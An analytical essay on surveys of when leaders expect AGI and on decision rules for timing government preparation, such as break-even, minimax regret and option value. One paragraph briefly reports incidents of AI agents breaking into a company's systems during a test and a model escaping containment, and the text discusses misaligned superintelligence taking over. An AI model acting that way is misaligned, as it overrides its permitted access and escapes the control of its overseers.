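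Business leaders have mostly predicted what AI will do to their own firms over the next three years, rather than when human-level AI will arrive. The typical IST respondent expected human-level AI by 2032, while most executives expected AI to have no effect on how many people they employ. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the executives' forecasts run only to about the end of 2028.

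### US national security practitioners

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It offered $150 for completing the survey, and about one in three did. Of these, 87 percent had served in the US government, typically for ten years, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the report, said at the launch that her institute had found such people very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

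The sample is not representative, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. All the respondents were based in the United States, and more than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who think AI is a passing fashion are unlikely to be in IST's networks or to spend 30 to 50 minutes on its questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute, the survey's funder and partner, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

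The questionnaire described "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" (artificial superintelligence) systems as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. These definitions don't include a test, a cost limit or a requirement that people outside the laboratory can use the system. The LEAP panel's definition is much stricter, so a respondent could reasonably give IST an earlier date than LEAP.

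Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AGI-like systems. The median 50 percent date was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents gave a 50 percent date of 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent gave one of 2035 or earlier.

The median forecast for the transition to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents said it would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that 81 percent expected the transition within ten years of AGI, but they don't make clear whether that is a percentage of all respondents or leaves out the 20. If it covers all respondents, almost everyone who expected superintelligence at all expected it within a decade of AGI. If it leaves out the 20, the share of the whole sample is closer to two-thirds.

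Nineteen respondents, about one in six, put their three years in an impossible order, for example with the 50 percent date before the 10 percent date. Two of them gave the years exactly backwards. Many experienced officials are probably not used to thinking about dates as probabilities, which is a reason to put more weight on the general range (early to mid-2030s) than on the exact year.

The practitioners agree with forecasters who expect AGI early, but not with forecasters in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the practitioners' dates as close to those of professional forecasters, but the forecasts they cite come from the AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI. LEAP's experts, who answered that same spring, gave much later dates.

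Thirty-nine percent of the respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, 39 percent were sceptical, and only 5 percent were very confident. This matters for any leader who plans to wait for convincing evidence before starting preparations that take a long time.

### Estimated risk and acceptable risk

IST also asked for the probability that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. The typical respondent therefore thought it would probably not happen. IST's publicity has muddled this result. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, says that 33 percent of respondents expected a loss of control, and Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen.

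The survey defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050, and 26 percent of respondents put the chance of one at 10 percent or more. Asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI, 35 percent said less than 1 percent, 26 percent said 5 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

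The report claims that 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable, but only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, nine chose the same range for both, and 22 chose a lower range for the risk. The 61 percent combines the first two groups, but choosing the same range doesn't mean that someone thinks the risk is too high. A person who estimates 2 percent and would accept 4 percent would choose the 1-to-5 percent range for both. According to a heading in the report's appendix, "most" experts put the risk above their own threshold. The actual figure is 45 percent, which still means that nearly half of those who answered both questions think their country is running a risk it should not accept.

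Respondents also doubted that the government could check what AI companies tell it. When asked in a free-text question what the national security community most misunderstands about AI, many complained of too few technical staff, too little spending on testing, and "no independent capacity for evaluation". One wrote that the policy community was poorly equipped to tell hype from technical reality. IST used language models to help sort the answers, and its researchers then read them in full. The report doesn't say how many respondents made this complaint. It was evidently common among them, but its prevalence among officials generally is unknown.

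The survey closed just before several AI incidents became public, and practitioners who were asked in May about loss of control might well give a higher number now. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed another on August 4. Two days later, *WIRED* reported that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had also escaped containment.

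### Legislators and local officials

No comparable survey seems to have asked legislators when they expect AGI. The largest study of elected officials, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. It surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

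The officials became more pessimistic about AI between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 37 percent expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35 percent expected it to be negative. A year later, 22 percent expected it to be positive and 55 percent negative. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out causes other than advances in AI, but they think further advances could produce similar jumps. If they are right, a law that looks impossible to pass this year may pass soon after the next surprising AI release, provided somebody has already drafted it.

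The officials expected AI to matter between 2025 and 2050. Forty-eight percent thought it would reduce jobs in their community, and 17 percent thought it would increase them. Seventy-six percent supported retraining, and 58 percent opposed a universal basic income. Yet 57 percent thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make any.

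Legislators are hard to survey. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2 percent.

Newer polls of people in government mostly concern AI as an office tool. PublicTechnology's *Two thirds of officials expect AI to benefit government* (2025) reports a 2025 YouGov poll of 101 British civil servants, in which 65 percent expected the government's plans for using AI to have a positive effect on the civil service. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) covers a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy with a commercial interest in how policymakers form opinions. In that survey, 27 percent said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Using AI tools or approving of them does not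 imply any view on when AGI will arrive.

Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, which campaigns for strict regulation of the most advanced AI, briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any AI that posed unacceptable risks.

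García Martínez blames a lack of time more than a lack of interest. An MP has perhaps three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems. The figures are a campaigner's impressions of people who agreed to a meeting, so they probably overstate how interested Parliament was. They may also understate how much members knew, since a campaigner has reason to present the briefings as necessary. But they are consistent with an earlier poll, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), in which 23 percent of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.

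One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met then publicly backed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. ControlAI had about three people working on British parliamentary advocacy, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The results it lists include two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, tabled in March 2026. Out-Law News has since reported a move by UK lawmakers to ban the development of superintelligent AI. A small, persistent group changed what dozens of legislators said in public about a subject most of them barely knew, but it is harder to tell whether it changed what they expect.

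### Business executives

Surveys of executives are much better, because central banks run several of them. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. In the American and British surveys, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identities and do not pay them. These precautions matter because paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors.

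More than 90 percent of the executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected the largest gain in productivity (2.3 percent), and British executives expected the largest loss of jobs (1.4 percent). American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

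These averages could hide a minority who expect much larger changes. Executives chose from five bands, and the outer bands were a rise or fall of more than 5 percent. Yotzov and colleagues counted every answer in an outer band as 7.5 percent, so an executive who expected AI to replace half the staff counted the same as one who expected it to replace 6 percent. Eight percent of executives expected a cut of more than 5 percent. If those executives expected a 30 percent cut on average, the overall expected cut would be 1.8 percentage points larger (0.08 × (30 − 7.5)), or about 2.5 percent in all.

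This problem does not affect the share of executives who expected no change, which was 63 percent for employment and 60 percent for productivity. An executive who thought AI would be doing most of the firm's cognitive work by the end of 2028 would be unlikely to give either answer.

These forecasts may be less reliable than the executives' usual ones. Their predictions of their own sales and employment a year ahead have closely matched outcomes, but that was in ordinary business conditions. Yotzov and colleagues warn that extrapolating from the recent past is prone to major errors when forecasting the effects of AI. The respondents also had limited experience with the technology. They used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28 percent did not use it at all.

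British executives surveyed between February and April 2025 expected AI to cut employment by 0.8 percent over three years. By the following winter, they expected 1.4 percent. Those who foresaw cuts thought that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than losing existing staff. Even a modest forecast of this kind immediately affects a chief executive's decision about how many junior staff to recruit.

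### Why public statements are weak evidence

Most leaders never answer a survey, so outsiders try to infer their beliefs from public statements. Donald Trump's statements show how unreliable this is. He initially favored light regulation, but by May 2026 he was reportedly considering government oversight of new AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*).

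In early November, Reuters (November 2026), in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (November 2026) in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*

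Trump may have changed his mind during those ten weeks. He may equally have held one view throughout and stressed different parts of it to different audiences. That view might be, for instance, that AI is powerful, that China is the main danger and that talk of extinction is exaggerated. None of the statements includes a date for AGI.

A statement is good evidence of a belief only if people without the belief would be unlikely to make it. Suppose a president who privately expects AGI soon would still call fears about it a hoax 40 percent of the time, to reassure voters or investors, and one who doesn't expect it would do so 60 percent of the time. A listener who began with each possibility at 50 percent should then be only 60 / (60 + 40) = 60 percent confident that the president doesn't expect AGI soon. Politicians also choose words that fit many beliefs. When an MP asked in January 2026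 what the British government was doing about AGI safety, the minister Kanishka Narayan gave an answer that would fit an expectation of AGI in 2028 or in 2060. He said that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Some observers have tried to read the American Congress in the same way. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a report in the newsletter Transformer, said lawmakers at a 2025 House hearing showed an awareness of AGI that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". For *What Washington says about AGI*, a blogger had one language model research every member's public statements and another score how seriously each member took AGI. The blogger warned that politicians change their opinions constantly. Scores like these measure what members find it useful to say, which is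 worth knowing but is not a forecast. A politically risky decision, such as taking money from a popular programme to pay for retraining, would reveal more about what a politician believes.

### Do policymakers adopt the industry's dates?

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, accuses policymakers of accepting AI companies' promises about AGI despite researchers' doubts. The main evidence is a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question didn't cover timing, so a researcher who doubted scaling could still expect AGI soon by another route. Salvaggio offers no survey of what policymakers believe, but the newer surveys allow a rough test of the accusation.

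| Group | When asked | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of leading AI companies | By early 2025 | AGI within five years |
| US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | AGI-like systems by 2032 (median) |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Even chance by 2047 of AI doing every task better and more cheaply than people |
| LEAP's AI experts | April–May 2026 | 80% chance of AGI this century; if so, even chance by 2050 |
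| Local US officials | 2022 and 2023 | 48% foresaw fewer local jobs by 2050, 17% more |
| Executives in four countries | November 2025–January 2026 | Over three years, 1.4% more productivity and 0.7% fewer jobs |

The practitioners' date of 2032 is closer to the industry forecasts than to that of the surveyed researchers. It falls two years after the end of the company heads' five-year window and 15 years before the researchers' 2047. It is still much later than the boldest claims, such as the prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

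That does not prove the respondents took their dates from industry. They answered nearly three years after the researchers did, when they had seen much more progress, and early forecasts of AI milestones have so far been more accurate than late ones. The sample also favours people who think AI is important. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of researchers may likewise overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field. IST's published findings don't show where respondents got their dates, so nobody can tell whether they borrowed industry's dates or reached similar ones independently.

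Many respondents were openly hostile to the companies' claims. Some wrote that companies manipulate the definition of AGI to attract investment, and others that the companies' models "fail drastically" in national security settings. But officials who distrust the companies may still start from their dates and add a few years if they cannot test the models themselves.

Critics of the AI industry also cite its leaders' views to persuade lawmakers. García Martínez, who campaigned for tighter control of AI companies, found that warning parliamentarians about the risk of extinction worked much better after they had seen a 2023 statement signed by Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

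Salvaggio's charge seems fair for some political statements. When von der Leyen said that AI approaching human reasoning was expected "next year", her date matched the boldest company forecasts but did not match any survey of researchers. The charge is unproven for officials in general. Business executives have mostly not adopted the industry's dates, even though they hear the same promises and are its customers.

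### Belief and planning

The executives' plans fit their expectations, because people who foresee a small effect within three years have little reason to reorganise the firm. Most of the officials who responded to IST, by contrast, expected AGI-like systems within a decade but described a government that was not preparing for them. Fifty-nine percent named speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, and 48 percent named legal and regulatory frameworks. "They think they have time to act, react, and plan," one respondent wrote of the national security community. In the report's foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan call this gap between judgment and action "the finding underneath all other findings".

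In a spring 2026 poll on Capitol Hill, only 11 percent of respondents thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, compared with 48 percent for the farm bill (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)).

A government that accepted the practitioners' median date and needed six years to build an income-support scheme would have to start in 2026 to have even a 50% chance of finishing before AGI-like systems arrived.

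## When to act and when to wait

A government deciding whether to start preparing needs to know how likely it is that starting now would get the work done before AGI arrives and starting in a few years would not. A 50 percent chance of finishing in time is not enough to justify starting now, because if AGI arrives late, a government that waits a few years could also finish in time, and would know more when it spent its money.

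### The years that an early start protects

Suppose the income-support scheme takes six years to build, and the choice is between starting in December 2026 and reconsidering four years later. Starting immediately would have the scheme working by the end of 2032, and starting after the delay would have it working by the end of 2036. The choice matters only if AGI arrives between those dates, because before then the scheme would be unfinished either way, and afterward it could be ready either way. For a lead time of T years and a delay of D years, this protected window runs from T to T + D years from now.

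In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He splits the forecast by American presidential term, with new terms beginning in January 2029, 2033 and 2037.

| AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability | Six-year scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2033 | 63% | Unfinished either way |
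| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | Ready only if started now |
| Later | 24% | Ready either way |

For a measure that takes two years, the window would be the presidential term that begins in 2029, and the probability would be 35 percent. Someone who expects AGI early therefore has a strong reason to start quick measures but a fairly weak reason to start slow ones.

LEAP's experts, using a stricter definition, gave AGI a roughly 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039. Their probability for the four years from 2033 must be lower, so it may be close to Kokotajlo's 13 percent. Kokotajlo thinks the scheme would probably come too late, while the LEAP experts think there is probably time to wait.

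### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015) warned in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that quantum computers will break the public-key encryption now in use. Systems that must keep secrets for a long time need to change first, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once the machine exists.

Mosca (2017) gives a test for when to act in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break the current encryption. If x + y > z, the organisation has reason to worry. With x = 10, y = 7 and z = 15, anything encrypted with the old system in years five to seven will become readable before its ten years are up. To avoid this, the organisation should have started migrating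 two years ago.

Most preparations for AGI have nothing to keep secret, so x is zero and the test is whether the lead time exceeds the time to arrival. But the length of a commitment also counts toward x. If the agency head needs a year to buy software and then signs a seven-year contract, the contract will end eight years from now. If AGI arrives in year five, the agency will pay for three more years of a product designed for a different workforce. A break clause after three years would reduce x from seven to three.

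The test treats z as a known number, and its conclusion, "worry", is not yet a decision. Mosca's 2015 paper estimated the odds of when the machine would arrive, and a leader has to do the same for AGI.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that AGI arrives in the protected window. Let L now stand for a loss, the one that the measure would avert in that case, and let c be the cost of starting now, which is wasted if AGI arrives outside the window. Starting now costs c. Waiting costs L with probability p, or p × L on average. The minister should start now if

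p × L > c,

so the break-even probability is c / L.

Using the same c for every case is a simplification. If AGI arrives late, a minister who waited would still have to pay for the measure eventually, so acting early wastes only the upkeep, the interest and the cost of redoing whatever has gone out of date.

In an example with invented figures, two unrelated measures would each avert a loss of £30 billion, and p is 30 percent. The average loss from waiting on either measure is therefore £9 billion. The first measure costs £2 billion and breaks even when p is 2/30, or about 6.7 percent, so the minister should start it. The second costs £12 billion and breaks even when p is 40 percent, so the minister should wait.

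The minister can decide on the £2 billion measure without settling the argument between advisers, because an adviser who puts p at 10 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent should both recommend starting. They disagree on the £12 billion measure, so better forecasts would be worth paying for there.

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a similar simplification in planning Boston's water supply. The planners first work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would leave the existing reservoirs less than 95 percent reliable, rather than starting with detailed forecasts of the region's climate. That divides all future climates into "too dry" and "wet enough", and climate scientists then have to estimate only how likely the dry ones are. But each group contains very different outcomes. The three-part division of arrival dates has the same defect,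 because it treats an AGI that arrives a month after the scheme opens the same as one that arrives three years later, when officials have had time to fix the scheme's faults.

### Minimax regret

Leaders who refuse to put a number on p can still use minimax regret, a rule that needs only a list of what might happen. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

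| Measure | Choice | Regret if AGI arrives in the window | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 billion | Start | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| £2 billion | Wait | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| £12 billion | Start | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| £12 billion | Wait | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Waiting on the cheap measure loses 30 but saves 2, so the regret is 28. Under this rule the minister starts both measures, including the one that failed the break-even test.

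The rules give different answers because minimax regret ignores p. Under minimax regret, the minister starts whenever c is less than L − c, which means less than half of L. The break-even rule would give the same answer if p were always 50 percent. With p at 30 percent, the two rules conflict on any measure that costs between £9 billion and £15 billion. Even if p were 1 percent, a minister following minimax regret would still spend £12 billion to avert an average loss of £0.3 billion.

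The break-even rule assumes that the minister has a usable probability and cares about the average result. The rule suits a government that makes hundreds of such bets and can absorb the ones it loses. Minimax regret assumes that the list of possibilities is right and that the choice should depend on the largest regret among them, however unlikely it is.

Minimax regret also has an odd weakness, which is that adding an option the minister would not choose can change the choice between the other two. Suppose a third option would gain £8 billion if AGI arrived outside the window and lose £40 billion if it arrived inside. The best possible result outside the window is now a gain of £8 billion, so the largest regret from starting the £12 billion measure rises to £20 billion. The largest regret from waiting is still £18 billion, and from the new option it is £28 billion, so the minister should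 now wait.

Forecasts of AGI are poor, but they contain some information. Minimax regret discards all of it, so it is hard to defend as the main guide to spending. It is more useful as a secondary check when credible estimates of p fall on both sides of the break-even point.

### What waiting can teach

Both calculations leave out what the minister could learn by waiting. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what the chance to learn is worth when a decision is irreversible. In their example, the owner of a piece of wild land can develop it now or later but cannot undo the development, and will know more later about the value of the wilderness. An owner who compares only the average value of each use today will develop too readily, because preserving the land keeps both choices open.

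Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this extra value as the difference between choosing after the facts are in and choosing before:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

Here A and B are the values of the two choices and E is the average over possible outcomes. The result is never negative, since a person who chooses after learning can always make the choice they would have made anyway. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in a 1994 book. A firm that can build a factory this year or next may do better to wait and see where prices go, even if the factory looks profitable today. Fisher shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, and that in both, waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something from it.

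Suppose the minister will find out in a year whether AGI will arrive in the window, and starting then would still be soon enough. The minister then buys the £12 billion measure only if it is needed, at an average cost of 30 percent of £12 billion, or £3.6 billion. Without the information, the best plan was to wait and accept an average loss of £9 billion, so the option value is the difference, £5.4 billion.

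But a year's delay also means the measure is ready a year later. If the window is four years long and AGI is equally likely in each of them, there is a 7.5 percent chance that it arrives in the year the delay gives up. The average cost of waiting a year and then deciding is

7.5% × 30 + 22.5% × 12 = £4.95 billion,

which is still far better than starting the expensive measure now. For the £2 billion measure, the same calculation gives £2.7 billion, which is worse than simply paying the £2 billion today. Even a year that would answer the question perfectly is not worth waiting for when the measure is cheap.

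No real year will be that informative. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved, and Ord thinks uncertainty about AI is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us. Ord's view may be a little too strong, since METR's findings in November 2026 led some forecasters to change their dates within days.

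News is also valuable only if it could change the decision. A report that lowered p from 30 to 20 percent would not change the decision on the cheap measure, which breaks even at 6.7 percent. One that raised p to 45 percent would reverse the decision on the expensive measure. A leader who wants to wait for evidence should be able to say what evidence they are waiting for and what they would do differently after seeing it.

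### When delay is irreversible too

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) deals with decisions in which acting and waiting both have irreversible effects. A government that forces power stations to install pollution controls cannot recover the money, which is a reason to wait. But pollution builds up in the meantime and some of it stays, which is a reason to act.

In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion and would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, but in ten years everyone will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives the policy a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but it compares adopting the policy now with never adopting it. Pindyck instead compares adopting it now with waiting ten years and adopting it only if the harm turns out to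 be high. If 2 percent of the pollution disappears naturally each year, waiting is worth $87 million more than acting now. If only 1 percent disappears, acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting. The right decision therefore depends on how long the damage lasts, which is a separate question from forecasting.

In this model, more uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting. If the harm will turn out to be either zero or $40 a ton, the average is unchanged, but waiting is then worth $506 million more than acting immediately, because the potential mistake is bigger. Someone could use this result to argue that wide disagreement about AGI is a reason to wait.

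The argument for waiting assumes that a government can still act later, which may not be true of AGI. In Pindyck's model, the government can still adopt the policy after ten years and stop the emissions. But if a government waits until AGI has arrived to start an income scheme that takes six years to build, the scheme won't be ready in time, so waiting removes the option it was supposed to preserve.

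Pindyck also considers policies that a government can partly reverse, recovering some of the cost, which makes acting early less costly. Leaders can often make a policy easier to reverse. For example, an agency can rent computers instead of buying them, and a legislature can pass a law that expires after five years unless renewed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for knowledge also makes a technology politically harder to control. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time the bad ones appear, the technology is so much a part of the economy that controlling it is slow, expensive and extremely difficult. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him on the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot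 be foreseen".

As the minister waits, the estimates of p and L in the break-even rule improve, but opposition to regulation grows. Companies that have built their business on AI agents will fight rules that would have cost them little before they started, and their customers may join them.

A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that societies have controlled some technologies well, which a literal reading of the dilemma would rule out. Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example, but the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima exposed the public to so little radiation that projected deaths from it round to zero. Airlines have become steadily safer for decades. In these industries, a small number of technically competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Regulators were slow to act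 on air pollution, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up, but they understood the chemistry and eventually caught up.

The same article warns that catching up counts as success only if natural systems can tolerate the delay and nothing collapses suddenly in the meantime. It also lists the risks that governments have handled badly: those with newly discovered causes, those that depend on how people and politicians respond, and those from broad, poorly defined capabilities. AGI fits all of these descriptions. It shares one advantage with nuclear power for now, in that only a few companies can build the most capable systems. That advantage will shrink if the ability spreads, which is a reason to put controls on developers early, even while the exact risks are unclear.

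### Does underpreparing cost more than overpreparing?

Many people who want governments to act now rely on an argument about unequal downsides, which Sarma and colleagues describe as common. It can be stated in four premises.

1. AGI could well arrive in the years that an early start would protect.
2. If it finds institutions unprepared, the losses will be very large, and some will be permanent.
3. Preparations started now would avert a good part of those losses.
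4. If AGI arrives late, early preparation wastes little, because much of it is useful anyway.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that institutions should start now even if they think AGI will probably come late. To illustrate the second premise, they imagine that AGI arrives in the early 2030s and companies release dangerous capabilities without safeguards. To illustrate the fourth, they imagine that it arrives in 2050, and that a country that began preparing in the 2020s has had experienced evaluators and a good monitoring system for longer than it needed them.

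The premises correspond to p, L and c, and if the numbers are right, the conclusion follows. But people often shorten the argument to "being unprepared would cost more than being prepared", which compares L with c and leaves out p. They also tend to use the whole loss from an unprepared transition, when L should be only the part that a given measure would avert. If the total loss were £1,000 billion and a measure would reduce it by 3 percent, L would be £30 billion. The third premise has the least evidence, since nobody has seen any of these measures work against AGI. Sarma and colleagues also concede that, on the shortest credible timelines, many preparations would not be ready in time, which weakens the first premise for measures that take a long time to prepare.

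Critics object that money spent on a speculative future is not available for hospitals or for present uses of AI. This is a reason to reject some measures but not others, and the break-even rule can account for it if c is the value of the best alternative use of the money rather than the amount spent. If the £2 billion would have produced £5 billion of benefits elsewhere, the break-even probability rises from 6.7 to 16.7 percent, so at p = 30 percent the minister should still start. If it would have produced £10 billion, the minister should not.

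Premature regulation is a more serious problem because its harms are hard to measure, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot, limits on open-source development that concentrate power in a few laboratories, and rules that hamper defensive uses of AI. A bad rule could even make L negative, if it leaves the country worse placed when AGI arrives. Defenders can reply that most early preparation is not regulation. A team learning to test models costs start-ups little, and a government can draft an emergency law without bringing it into force. This reply works for evaluators and draft laws, but not for binding limits on developers now. Anyone who wants those has to argue that the particular rule would do more good than harm, and Collingridge's point about growing opposition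 is probably their best argument.

The last objection is that this reasoning can justify any amount of spending. If L is large enough, p × L exceeds c however small p is, and advocates of every additional safety project can cite the same catastrophe. Part of the reply is that each project gets credit only for the loss it averts beyond what earlier projects avert. Suppose three projects cost £2 billion each, and the first would avert £30 billion in losses, the second a further £10 billion and the third a further £3 billion. At p = 30 percent they are worth £9 billion, £3 billion and £0.9 billion, so the minister should fund only the first two.

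AGI may be fairly likely to arrive in the window, but the chance that one particular committee or treaty clause prevents a catastrophe is minute, and nobody knows how minute. Defenders can point out that a 13 percent chance of arrival is close to the chance of rolling a particular number with one die, and that governments insure against much less likely events, but neither point makes any one measure more likely to work. Opponents can also claim enormous stakes, such as that excessive caution would delay cures for major diseases or hand the technology to a hostile state. The comparison then depends on small probabilities that neither side can estimate.

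Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, with timing that depends on the subject. Institutions should plan security measures around the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being surprised by a dangerous capability is far worse than building a testing programme too soon. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, provided the funding and administrative systems already exist.

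That is sensible for cheap measures, but the minister still has to decide about the expensive scheme. Often the best course is to split it. Passing the law and building the payment system might cost £2 billion of the £12 billion and take four of the six years. The government could then put off the rest, which would take two more years, until the evidence is stronger. Formal planning methods such as robust decision making and adaptive pathways help to identify where to split a scheme.

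### What to leave for later AI

If AI is going to become extremely capable, perhaps people should leave some of the work to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) examines a strong version of this idea, which holds that alignment is the only thing worth working on now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, will take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one will solve the remaining problems better than people could.

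MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the argument for waiting. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a laboratory that spends more today on searching for drugs by hand only gets them a few years earlier. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later. But they think the argument fails for problems that arise before AI can solve them. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. Others could not use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

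Waiting also fails where the problem comes late but the chance to deal with it comes early. Governments are now settling norms on autonomous weapons that may determine how many drones they build later. Negotiators expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last big space treaty has stood for nearly 60 years. AI may not be able to speed up treaties and training much, and political leaders who have not learned the basics beforehand may be unable to keep up.

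Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that the United States and China each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. The two countries could then agree in advance that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. The example rests on the strong assumption that each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

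AI could shorten only some parts of the income scheme's six years. It might write and test the payment software in weeks, but it could not make legislators agree on who deserves the money or persuade claimants to trust a new system. A minister who expects such help should therefore begin with the politics and leave the software until last. Departments that want to show early progress usually do the reverse.

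Officials also need to be able to use advanced AI when it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that procurement rules and worries about data privacy could keep advanced systems out of government when they would help most. Changing those rules now takes few resources and would be useful even if AGI were decades away.

### Planning mainly for early or for late arrival

People who work on AI risk have a related debate about which arrival dates to plan for. The best choice depends on how likely each date is and how much the same effort would achieve if AGI arrived then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, calls the second factor leverage. If early arrival has a probability of 20 percent and late arrival 80 percent, a project aimed at early arrival needs more than four times the leverage of one aimed at late arrival to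 be the better choice.

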